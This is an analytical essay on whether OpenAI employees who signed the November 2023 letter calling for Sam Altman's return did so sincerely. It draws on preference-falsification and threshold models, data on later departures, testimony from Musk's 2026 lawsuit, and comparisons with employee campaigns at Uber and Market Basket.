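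Still, an OpenAI employee who fell out with Altman risked losing unvested PPUs and the goodwill of colleagues, but could have found work elsewhere, since OpenAI's rivals were trying to hire its staff that same weekend. One reader in a 2023 online discussion compared the letter to the Anticharter, a declaration that people in communist Czechoslovakia signed in public for fear of losing their jobs. Those people had few other employers to turn to, because the state controlled nearly every job.

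### Why people sign what they don't believe

The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of behaviour "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It means stating in public a preference one does not hold in private, because of social pressure. Ordinary lying is broader, since it can be about things other than preferences and have other motives.

In Kuran's account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the outcome itself, how others will treat them, and the discomfort of not being true to themselves. In a large group, one person's statement barely affects the outcome, so people mainly weigh reputation against self-respect. This fits the letter well, because not signing could soon affect how colleagues treated someone.

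Kuran also points out that people who falsify their preferences mislead each other. A reluctant signer adds a name to the list, and the next reluctant employee takes that name as real support. The pressure to sign can therefore grow even if no one's private opinion changes.

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) describes how such a process can unfold. In a threshold model, each person joins an action once a certain number or share of others have joined. This is the person's threshold, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

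Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from zero to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of zero breaks a window, the person with a threshold of one joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, the instigator would riot alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker.

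The same thing can happen with a letter. Imagine two companies with 100 employees each. At both, 30 people want the chief executive back and 70 don't, and staff can see the list of names as it grows. At Company A, all 30 supporters sign at once. At Company B, 29 sign at once, but the other dislikes the wording and will sign only after 35 colleagues have. Of the remaining 70 at each company, 60 will sign once the list is long enough, and 10 will never sign.

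| Names needed before a person signs | Employees at Company A | Employees at Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 29 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 35 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Never signs | 10 | 10 |

At Company A, the 30 supporters sign, and then so do ten people who needed to see 30 names first. Ten more sign once the list reaches 40, and this continues until it has 90 names. At Company B, the list stops at 29 because nobody is willing to be the thirtieth. Exactly 30 percent of the staff at each company want the chief executive back, but 90 percent sign at Company A and 29 percent at Company B.

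These thresholds were chosen to make the difference as large as possible. In a real company, they would be less evenly spaced, and one person's doubts about the wording would rarely matter so much. But the example shows that we can't infer private opinion from a signature rate unless we also know how people responded to each other's signatures.

People who waited for others to sign may still have been sincere. The OpenAI letter threatened resignation, which is risky for one person but powerful when hundreds do it together. A wholehearted supporter of Altman could sensibly have waited until a few hundred colleagues had signed, just as a worker who wants a strike may not want to walk out alone. When each signature prompts more, the later signers could therefore be reluctant people giving in or willing people who had been waiting for others to join them.

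### Can the hourly counts reveal a cascade?

If the rounded hourly counts are exact, 56 percent of the people who had not signed by 6 am did so by 8:45 am. Of those who still had not signed, 42 percent did so by 11:11 am, and 54 percent of the rest signed by 2:10 pm.

We can't tell from the counts alone whether employees signed sincerely or in a cascade of growing pressure. Sincere employees would produce numbers like these if many signed early in the morning, as they woke up and read their messages, and fewer signed later because fewer were left. A cascade could produce the same numbers, because pressure would speed up signing as the list filled, while the reluctance of the people still missing would slow it down.

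The names are more informative. A user called PatrickLV posted the question *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505* on the forecasting site Manifold. He wrote there that the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, was largely absent from the early list, apart from Sutskever. Another user had suggested that some people hadn't signed at once because it was late at night, and PatrickLV agreed that this added noise. But if people were missing only because they were asleep, every team should have been missing roughly the same proportion of its members.

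This pattern suggests that at least some people deliberately held back. It may also show that the pressure to sign varied within the company. Few superalignment researchers had signed, so staying off the list was less conspicuous for them than it would have been in a sales team where everyone had signed.

OpenAI's London staff could provide another test, because 6 am in San Francisco is 2 pm in London. If they were missing from the first 505 names as often as their Californian colleagues, sleep was not the main reason for the missing names. The shared document's edit history, if it still exists, would be better evidence, though Google Docs crashed under the load and some people may have had to wait to add their names. Even exact times would leave some doubt, since teammates who signed within minutes of each other may have been following a manager or may have agreed with the letter.

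### Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal

The most detailed first-hand account of not signing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so". He did not say who had pressured him or how.

By Monday morning, Aschenbrenner thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected to the letter because it "didn't call for an independent board", which he considered a basic requirement of corporate governance. That is not quite fair, since the signers asked the directors to appoint two new lead independent directors before resigning. But the signers didn't say how independent the rest of the board should be, and they named the kind of people they wanted.

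He told Patel that the two most senior non-signers were Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Leike had separately posted that the board should resign. At least two of the roughly 23 non-signers therefore agreed with one of the letter's main demands, so not signing is weak evidence that someone supported the board.

Aschenbrenner's troubles with management had another cause, a memo he had written arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and he says human resources then gave him a formal warning. In 2024, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI, what he had been doing during the board crisis, and whether he and his team "were loyal to the company". OpenAI then fired him.

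Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had dismissed him for leaking information. By his account, the company told staff the same thing. He says the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing the sensitive parts, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. The company pointed to a line about planning for AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation and objected to his conversations with outsiders about policy. He says he was told that OpenAI fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

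Nearly all of these details come from Aschenbrenner. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, so its reasons for firing him are public mainly through his account.

Even by his own account, OpenAI did not give the letter as a reason for firing him. He mentioned it as one of several ways he had annoyed people, along with his complaints about security and his questions about partnerships with authoritarian governments. He had also been promoted a few months before he was fired, which would be surprising if the company had judged him disloyal in November. But the lawyer's question suggests that OpenAI still cared, months later, about what he had done that weekend.

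OpenAI dismissed him just before the first instalment of his equity was due to vest. He put its value at close to $1 million and said the company still offered it to him, but he refused to sign the exit agreement. A recent hire who worried in November 2023 about being pushed out within a year would have had a similar sum in mind.

### Other reports of pressure

Some employees told Business Insider in December 2023 that they had felt pressure to sign. In 2025, a commenter on Garrison Lovely's article about OpenAI's lawyers reported knowing "a bunch of people" who did not fully support the letter but signed because of "overwhelming pressure". The commenter guessed that such people were a minority of the signers, and added that those who had signed out of fear were unlikely to admit it to anyone they didn't know well.

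Even if this estimate is right and only a minority of the 747 signers were insincere, the letter's real supporters may have been less than half the staff. It would have taken only 363 insincere signatures. But someone who "didn't fully support" the letter may still have wanted Altman back and disliked only the threat to join Microsoft. The commenter gave no names or numbers, and the friends may all have worked in one part of the company.

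Altman and Brockman reportedly also tried to influence the staff themselves. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched parts of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board had heard reports of the two men calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup."

McCauley was under oath, but she was repeating what others had told the board, and she was on the opposite side of the dispute from Altman. Reports of her testimony don't include how many calls he made, who received them or whether they came before the letter. If he did make the calls, he was trying to persuade people, which is different from threatening them. But he might soon have been running the company again, so an employee who took a call from him on Saturday could reasonably have expected him to notice whether they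 signed on Monday.

### What happened to the people who did not sign?

In *OpenAI #8* (June 2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that what happened to the non-signers could show whether people had signed freely. If a huge portion of them had left within six months, he wrote, the most charitable reading was that people who disagreed with the company's direction had felt unwelcome or thought their work was harmful. If OpenAI had instead frozen out the non-signers and retaliated against them, that would mean many people had signed to protect themselves and the claim of 95 percent approval was "meaningless".

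Mowshowitz made these points conditionally and did not count anyone. Transformer also wrote that many non-signers had since left, but gave no number. The best available figures come from PatrickLV, who compared leaked copies of the letter with a public spreadsheet of departures and tried to verify the names. In an early tally, he found that 10 percent of the people missing from the 702-name copy had left (7 of roughly 68), compared with 3 percent of the signers. He updated the figures after Murati announced her departure in September 2024.

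| Position on the leaked lists | Employees | Known departures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 names | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Added by the 702nd name | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not among the 702 names | about 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

If the last group had left at the same rate as the signers, fewer than four of its members would have left, instead of 19. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. PatrickLV's count of 37 departures among the 702 signers also seems sound, because a separate Sherwood News analysis published that month found 41 among the same people.

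The count for the others is less certain. Several of the departures were reported by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was not among the 702 names. He knew the safety researchers best, so PatrickLV was more likely to hear about their departures than about those of, say, accountants. A reader also doubted that two of the 19 had been full-time employees, but removing them lowers the rate only to 26 percent.

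A bigger problem is that most of these 68 people eventually signed. The final count was 747, so about 45 of them added their names after the last leaked copy, and no public list shows who they were. Of the 19, Aschenbrenner identified only himself, Karpathy and Leike as never having signed. The departure rate among people who never signed could therefore have been anywhere from 13 percent (3 of 23) to 83 percent (19 of 23).

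Even a high rate of departures among employees who did not sign would not show that OpenAI punished them, because many of the people who left had worked on safety and had other reasons to go. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 employees who worked on the safety of AGI were still there. He said people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Leike gave a similar reason when he resigned, and Karpathy said that no particular event had led him to leave.

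Safety researchers who had signed left too, so even if signing protected their positions, it did not make them want to stay. John Schulman, a co-founder, and Steven Bills had both signed the letter, and Sherwood News reported that they went to Anthropic, a rival lab.

PatrickLV later did a fuller count by team. Only about half of the superalignment and policy research teams were still at OpenAI, compared with about 90 percent of everyone else. Yet the policy researchers had signed as quickly as anyone. On other teams, late signers were about as likely to have stayed as early signers. He had expected OpenAI to use the speed of signing as a test of loyalty, but concluded that the figures did not support this.

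So what people worked on seems to have mattered more than when they signed. PatrickLV had also heard privately that OpenAI began withholding resources from the superalignment team soon after Altman returned. If so, the company may have been punishing the whole team because many of its members hadn't signed, or may have decided to spend the resources on products. Aschenbrenner said that the company had broken its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to the team's work, but he presented this as one example of a wider habit of breaking commitments.

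Public information is not enough to test Mowshowitz's suggestion properly. That would take a list of everyone on the superalignment team in November 2023, showing who had signed by the end of the day. If signers and non-signers on the same team had left at the same rate, retaliation against individuals would be an unlikely explanation.

### How seriously should we take the pressure?

Nobody has documented a case in which OpenAI punished an employee for not signing. Leike kept his job for almost six months and then resigned. This is a good reason to doubt that the company used the list to find people to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence about why people signed. On the Monday, nobody knew how Altman would treat the non-signers. An employee who thought he might hold a refusal against them had a reason to sign, and Toner later said that some staff had been afraid of retaliation.

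The signers of the November 2023 letter had no option to hide their names. Anonymity was possible in the June 2024 open letter about AI risks, and all four of the 13 signers who were working at OpenAI at the time chose it, according to the list Mowshowitz reprinted. They were criticising their employer, though, which is riskier than declining to support its former chief executive.

Pressure from colleagues can also be a sign of real support. Someone who messages a dozen teammates at midnight asking them to sign, or argues with those who hesitate, probably believes in the cause. The "overwhelming pressure" would be hard to explain if OpenAI's staff had been mostly indifferent to Altman. Kuran's theory allows for people who urge others to sign to look loyal themselves, but the researchers who had resigned on Friday clearly weren't doing that.

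Only a few people have reported pressure, several of them anonymously. Preference falsification would explain why there are so few, since people who signed out of fear have little reason to say so. But the same argument could excuse a lack of evidence for pressure at any company. It is also weaker for people who have left OpenAI. At least 37 signers had left by late September 2024, and any who signed against their will had less to fear from admitting it than colleagues who were still there.

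## Did signers back Altman, or only the company's survival?

An employee who didn't want Altman as chief executive could still have signed the November 2023 letter, even if she didn't fear her colleagues or think about her equity, because she believed OpenAI would fall apart without him. By the end of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, three signers had said under oath that they had feared such a collapse. Two of them had also accused Altman of deceiving people.

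### Three outcomes and one letter

On the Monday the letter came out, the crisis could have ended in at least three ways. Altman could return, or Shear or another new chief executive could take over and keep most of the staff. The staff could also leave, many of them for Microsoft, and OpenAI could fall apart. Employees who wanted a new chief executive and an intact company had no letter to sign.

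The table shows four ways an employee might have ranked these outcomes. It leaves out anyone who most wanted a collapse.

| Ranking, from best to worst | What such an employee might think | Prefers Altman's return to a collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, new chief executive, collapse | Likes working for Altman but could accept a successor | Yes |
| Altman, collapse, new chief executive | Would rather follow Altman to Microsoft than stay under anyone else | Yes |
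| New chief executive, Altman, collapse | Wants a different leader, but would take Altman over losing the company | Yes |
| New chief executive, collapse, Altman | Would rather lose the company than have Altman back | No |

If employees think that only Altman's return can prevent a collapse, everyone in the top three rows has a reason to sign, and their signatures look the same. But the employee in the third row would have been happy to see Altman go if the board could have kept the company together, so her signature is sincere without being an endorsement of him.

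Whether an employee signs also depends on how likely she thinks a collapse is. Suppose she values an intact company under a new chief executive at 100, Altman's return at 60 and a collapse at 0. She thinks that if the letter fails, OpenAI will collapse with probability p and otherwise carry on under the new chief executive. Failure is then worth 100 × (1 − p) to her on average. This is less than 60 if p is above 40 percent, in which case she should want the letter to succeed.

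If she puts the risk of collapse at 20 percent, failure is worth 80 and she should hope the board holds out. If her colleagues then persuade her that the risk is 70 percent, failure is worth only 30 and she should want Altman back, even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

### Where did the fear of collapse come from?

That weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company could not survive without Altman. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

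Sutskever described a similar exchange when lawyers in Musk's case questioned him on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the discussion site LessWrong, he recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he remembered her putting it even more directly. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

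The signers quoted Toner's reply in the letter but left out the executives' prediction that had prompted it. An employee who read the letter on Sunday night could easily have thought that the directors themselves had proposed letting the company fail. Even in context, the reply was alarming, because a director who thinks the mission might justify losing the company may not try very hard to save it. An employee who heard about the exchange therefore had a reason to raise her estimate of p.

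In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said people inside the company had heard that either Altman would return immediately, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She said that these were never the only options and that the final deal was neither of them.

The terms of the deal partly support her, since Altman returned without a board seat and D'Angelo stayed. But because Altman did return, the deal can't show whether OpenAI would have survived under someone else.

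Toner also said that some employees were afraid to oppose Altman because he had retaliated against them or others for past criticism. Once colleagues started calling for his return to save the company, she said, these people found it hard to object, since he might win and make their lives miserable. An employee in that position could have preferred a new chief executive, kept quiet about it, and signed.

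Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had a motive to explain away a letter that nearly the whole staff had signed against her. She also didn't name the employees she described as afraid. Her account of the two options is more credible than her account of employees' fears because it matches the letter's demands and Sutskever's testimony about what the executives said.

The directors were also considering an option not mentioned in the letter. Sutskever testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

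A merger with Anthropic could have kept much of the staff's work going without Altman. But many employees might have seen a takeover as another form of collapse, and news of the talks could have made them trust the board even less.

### What the trial decided

The sworn evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

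On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it (Tolomia, 2026, *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle*). Because the case was decided on the statute of limitations, the verdict is not evidence of whether Altman had been honest or why employees signed the letter.

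### Rosie Campbell

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety as a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed only because she feared that, without Altman, its employees would end up at Microsoft. She thought Microsoft would be even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. As she understood it at the time, Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

She signed a threat to join Microsoft because she didn't want people to go there. If she expected the board to give in, signing was a sensible way to keep the staff at OpenAI, since the signers would carry out the threat only if the board refused.

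Campbell was comparing two employers on safety, so she could have thought poorly of Altman's record and still preferred OpenAI under him to Microsoft. Her reasoning also shows how an employee could worry about safety without siding with the board.

Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so they presumably expected her to help their case. But she also told the jury that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

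Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, found it hard to take Campbell seriously and wondered why she was there. Campbell had been neither a director nor an executive, and she hadn't witnessed any decisions that affected Musk's donations. Those are reasonable objections to her as a witness on Musk's claims. But she is more useful on the letter because she was an ordinary employee, as nearly all of its signers were.

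Her memory is a bigger concern, because she testified two and a half years after signing, and her view of the company had worsened in between. When she resigned in 2024, she wrote to colleagues that she was unsettled by some of the changes over roughly the past year and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *AI Safety Researcher Quits OpenAI, Saying Its Trajectory Alarms Her*). Much of the unease she described came after the letter, so she may have trusted Altman more in November 2023 than she later remembered. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also told the court that Altman's return had left her worried about the new directors, who she thought had less safety experience than the old ones.

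Her reason for signing would help explain why OpenAI's policy researchers signed as quickly as anyone. But PatrickLV's figures suggest that many of them later left. People who sign to save a company rather than support its leader may well leave once the danger has passed, though the figures would also fit people who trusted Altman when they signed and lost faith in him later.

### Ilya Sutskever

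Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. He testified that he had thought firing Altman was the right response. He didn't send Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Ilya Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

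Sutskever publicly regretted the dismissal, but his testimony gives little sign that he had come to trust Altman again. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he told the trial Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His doubts were about how he and the other directors had handled the dismissal. In his deposition he said that they had rushed the process because the board was inexperienced.

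Sutskever also admitted that parts of the memo rested on second-hand information. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her claims with several of the people they concerned. One accusation was that Altman had tried to avoid an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Sutskever said he had believed he knew the facts but later realised he did not. This weakens the memo as evidence about Altman, but it doesn't change what Sutskever believed about him when he signed.

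When the lawyers also asked Sutskever about money, he said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. His own lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth, but by the time of the trial it was worth about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him good reason not to harm the company. They don't explain his testimony that he had signed despite thinking its chief executive was a liar, because saying so hardly helped OpenAI.

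He was not typical of the other signers, though. No other signer had voted to dismiss Altman, and none had as much reason to feel responsible if the company collapsed. He also told the court that he had avoided the internet that weekend and was at first unaware of the employee revolt.

### Mira Murati

It is harder to say what Murati wanted. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. It also quotes her as saying that he was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) applies that phrase to Musk, but also reports her saying that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. The evidence that she distrusted him therefore does not depend on the disputed quote.

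Murati was also the first to sign the letter, according to AIChief's *Mira Murati's Deposition* (2026), a rewrite of an article in The Verge. If so, the first signer of the letter demanding Altman's return was the executive who had supplied much of the evidence against him. Field wrote in the original article, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026), that Murati's evidence mostly confused her own story.

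Her testimony makes more sense if we separate trusting Altman from wanting him in charge. She said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She may have wanted him to stay only because of the danger, or she may have thought he was the best person for the job despite how he had treated her. In the second case, she belongs in the top row of the table, even though she thought he sometimes deceived people.

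While Altman was out of office, he texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports the exchange, which was shown at the trial. Her reply fits her later account of a company in serious trouble and, unlike her testimony, was written during the crisis.

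Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all signed the letter and later gave evidence critical of OpenAI or its chief executive. A comparison of OpenAI's few public critics with the 747 signers therefore counts these three in both groups.

### Signers who wanted Altman himself

The three witnesses are only 0.4 percent of the signers, and they were not a random sample. Murati and Sutskever were senior executives who had complained about Altman before the letter, and Campbell worked on safety. Musk's lawyers wanted witnesses who would damage Altman or show that OpenAI had changed for the worse, so they had no reason to look for an engineer who had signed because she trusted Altman.

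*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI's "chief futurist" and several other witnesses disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. Altman told the jury that "incredible team spirit and teamwork" was one of the most special things about OpenAI. He was explaining a 2017 dispute with Musk, not the letter. His description fits a staff that felt strongly about the company and its leaders, but a defendant would be expected to praise his own company.

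The resignations before the letter are stronger evidence of personal support for Altman. When Pachocki, Madry and Sidor quit on the Friday evening, OpenAI still had nearly all its staff, so resigning could only make a collapse more likely. An employee who wanted above all to keep the company intact would have stayed and argued with the board. The same reasoning applies to the dozens who announced on Sunday night that they were leaving. They all seem to have preferred leaving to working under a new chief executive chosen by that board, which puts them in or near the second row of the table.

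Their resignations may have been as much a protest against the board's conduct as a sign of trust in Altman, but they can't be explained as attempts to save OpenAI.

Sutskever's testimony is further evidence of support for Altman. Keach Hagey had reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer the dismissal. He denied this in his deposition but said that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". As a founder who had worked at OpenAI for eight years, he was better placed than the outside directors to predict the reaction. Such a large misjudgment suggests that Altman had more support among the staff than his critics in OpenAI's leadership realised, although the way the board dismissed him may have created some of that support.

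Campbell's fear that her colleagues would end up at Microsoft made sense only if enough of them might leave. If everyone had signed only to prevent a collapse, and nobody would really have left, there would have been no collapse to prevent. Some of those willing to leave may have been loyal to Altman, while others may have been angry with the board or worried about their equity.

A mass departure would not have required many committed leavers, because Granovetter's thresholds apply to leaving a company as well as to signing a letter. Suppose that 100 of OpenAI's 770 employees would have followed Altman whatever their colleagues did, another 200 would have left once those 100 had gone because their teams could no longer do their work, and a further 300 would have left once 300 colleagues had gone. In that case, 78 percent of the staff would have left, although only 13 percent would have gone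 regardless of what others did.

These numbers are invented, but they show how loyalty and fear could together have produced the letter. The other 670 employees could all have preferred a new chief executive and still signed, because they correctly believed that the company would lose most of its staff if Altman didn't return. The former employee who told Lovely that many colleagues had signed to save OpenAI may have been describing a company like this. But a letter with 747 names could also have come from a company where several hundred employees admired Altman and would have wanted him back whatever the risk.

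## Can staff support for a leader coexist with a poor culture?

Even if several hundred signers did admire Altman, their company could still have handled risk badly or made life hard for people who complained. Support for a leader is easier to compare with culture at companies where staff campaigned for a removed chief executive and outsiders also investigated his management.

Employees at two American companies campaigned for a former leader's return even though investigators had already found serious problems there. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees of Uber, the ride-hailing company, asked for Travis Kalanick to return. In 2014 workers at Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, went six weeks without pay to get Arthur T. Demoulas back.

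### Uber, 2017

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at Uber, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation there. The next day Uber hired two lawyers from Covington & Burling, Tammy Albarrán and Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. They were to review the issues Fowler had raised and "diversity and inclusion at Uber more broadly" (Covington & Burling, 2017). A second law firm received 215 claims of sexual harassment and other misconduct, and Uber fired more than 20 people as a result, according to Business Insider's *Here's the 13-page report that's shaking up Uber's culture*.

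In June Uber's board adopted the recommendations of Holder's team, and the company published them in 13 pages. One recommendation was that Uber rewrite its stated values. Uber kept the full report private to protect the people who had complained, according to DW's *Uber boss Kalanick steps down for a while*. The published pages list remedies but no findings, though Insurance Journal (2017) inferred from them that Uber had permitted misconduct, had few policies to protect its employees and had little board supervision. David Bonderman, a director, resigned that week after making what he called an inappropriate remark about women at a company meeting.

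Kalanick went on leave, saying he needed to work on "Travis 2.0", and resigned a week later under pressure from investors. An employee then wrote to the board asking for his return "in an operational role" and invited colleagues to add their support. According to the letter, more than 1,100 full-time employees did so in under 12 hours. Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* printed the letter in full and put the supporters at nearly 10 percent of the workforce, excluding drivers. Supporters logged in to a shared document with their company credentials, and Axios was given the letter on condition that it left out their names.

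The employee who wrote the letter conceded that "Travis is flawed, as we all are", but argued that he could "evolve into the leader we need". Uber's staff had just been through four months of investigations, and these 1,100 people still wanted Kalanick back. Some may have been thinking of their equity, since Uber was still private and paid many employees partly in shares. The board didn't reinstate him, and in August it chose a new chief executive.

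If 1,100 people were nearly 10 percent of the staff, Uber had a little over 11,000 employees. Even if a different person made each of the 215 claims, only about 2 percent of employees complained. Harassment can do great harm to a few people while most of their colleagues never see it, so the fact that Kalanick's supporters outnumbered the people who complained by five to one would have been a poor defence of him. At a company the size of OpenAI in 2023, 2 percent of the staff would be 15 people.

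Uber is a weaker test of near-unanimous support, because about 90 percent of employees hadn't signed the letter when Axios published it. Its author said most of them hadn't seen it yet, so we don't know how many more would have signed. The case does show that a thousand employees can want a leader back even when they have every reason to know about misconduct under him.

### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket had 71 stores and 25,000 non-union employees when its board fired Demoulas in June 2014. A rival branch of his family, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, had gained control of the board. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), a business-school case study, describes what the staff did next.

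On 18 July most of the chain's 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. Labour law didn't protect them, and the board soon fired eight managers it believed were leading the protest. Store employees picketed in their own time and urged customers to shop elsewhere. In less than two weeks, sales fell by more than 90 percent and the company let all its part-time workers go. The protesters ignored two deadlines the new chief executives set for returning to work. On 27 August Demoulas and his side of the family agreed to buy the other side's shares for $1.6 billion, and he got his job back.

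There is no count of how many of the 25,000 employees supported him. The head-office staff, warehouse workers and drivers together made up only about 2 percent of the workforce. The closest figure to a signature rate is from 2013, when the board was first considering removing him and nearly every store director wrote to it that firing him would "cause significant damage to this company". That is close to the rate at OpenAI, but it covers only about 70 managers, who had worked there for an average of 34 years.

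The walkout is much stronger evidence of sincere support than the OpenAI letter, because participants gave up six weeks' pay with no promise of other jobs. There was some social pressure, and employees who didn't join reported harassment, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of people would go unpaid for that long just to keep their colleagues happy.

The staff had good reasons to want Demoulas back. Full-time cashiers started at $12 an hour, and the company paid the equivalent of 15 to 20 percent of an eligible employee's annual wages into a profit-sharing fund. Only about 5 percent of full-time store staff left each year. Most managers had started in the stores as teenagers. The staff feared that without Demoulas the owners would sell the company, leading to lower pay and worse benefits.

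The record on safety was much worse. In April 2011 an employee at the store in Rindge, New Hampshire, fell 11 feet onto a concrete floor, breaking bones and injuring his head. Managers lifted him into a wheelchair and pushed him to the loading dock to wait for a relative to drive him to hospital, rather than calling an ambulance. The account comes from a US Department of Labor press release about two of the chain's stores, *US Labor Departments OSHA proposes more than $589,000 in fines*.

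Federal inspectors alleged 30 violations at the two stores. They had previously cited Market Basket for similar hazards at other branches, and the company had fixed those hazards there but not across the chain. They classed four of the 30 violations as willful, meaning an employer either intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to its workers' safety. The company contested the citations, then settled in 2012 for $400,000. It also agreed to hire a full-time safety director and train all its staff every year, according to the US Department of Labor's *DeMoulas Super Markets agrees to correct hazards, enhance employee safety*.

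Demoulas had been chief executive since 2008, so these failures happened under him. They came three years before the walkout, though, and the settlement may have made the stores safer by then. This evidence also doesn't show that Market Basket was a bad employer, since so few of its staff left. The company paid its workers generously but was careless about their safety, and an employee who had never been hurt at work might have known only about the pay.

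### Was the board's complaint true?

Market Basket resembles OpenAI most closely in the reason for the dismissal. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling on a later dispute at the company, quotes the directors' 2014 explanation. They cited Demoulas's "failure to provide information to the Board" and his failure to meet its members when they asked. At the later trial, he admitted that he had not given them the information they wanted.

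A board removed a popular and successful chief executive, complaining that he withheld information from it, and his staff forced it to take him back. The complaint was true, but the cashiers and drivers who supported him were in no position to know that. Their loyalty was real, but it was not evidence of how he dealt with the directors.

Some of what made him popular with employees also caused the conflict, because it gave directors a reason to distrust him. In 2009 he planned to pay employees an extra bonus of $20 million to $40 million. When directors asked whether he should have sought their approval, he told them that his style was "not to come back to this board to request and ask for permission", according to minutes that Ton and colleagues quote.

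The directors who fired Demoulas were not neutral, because they answered to relatives who had wanted to sell their shares for years. In 2010, after an 18-month investigation, a retired judge hired by the board rejected allegations that Demoulas had made improper deals with companies owned by his wife and brothers-in-law. Employees could therefore reasonably suspect that he was fired because of the family feud, even though the stated reason was accurate.

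Laster also concluded that Demoulas had led the walkout while keeping his distance from it. Before the dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers would lock their doors if the other side of the family fired him. He denies any part in the protest. Whoever began it, hundreds of people gave up their wages, so a revolt that starts at the top can still have sincere followers. Senior staff reportedly drafted the OpenAI letter, but that doesn't prove the other signers were insincere either.

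### The second dismissal

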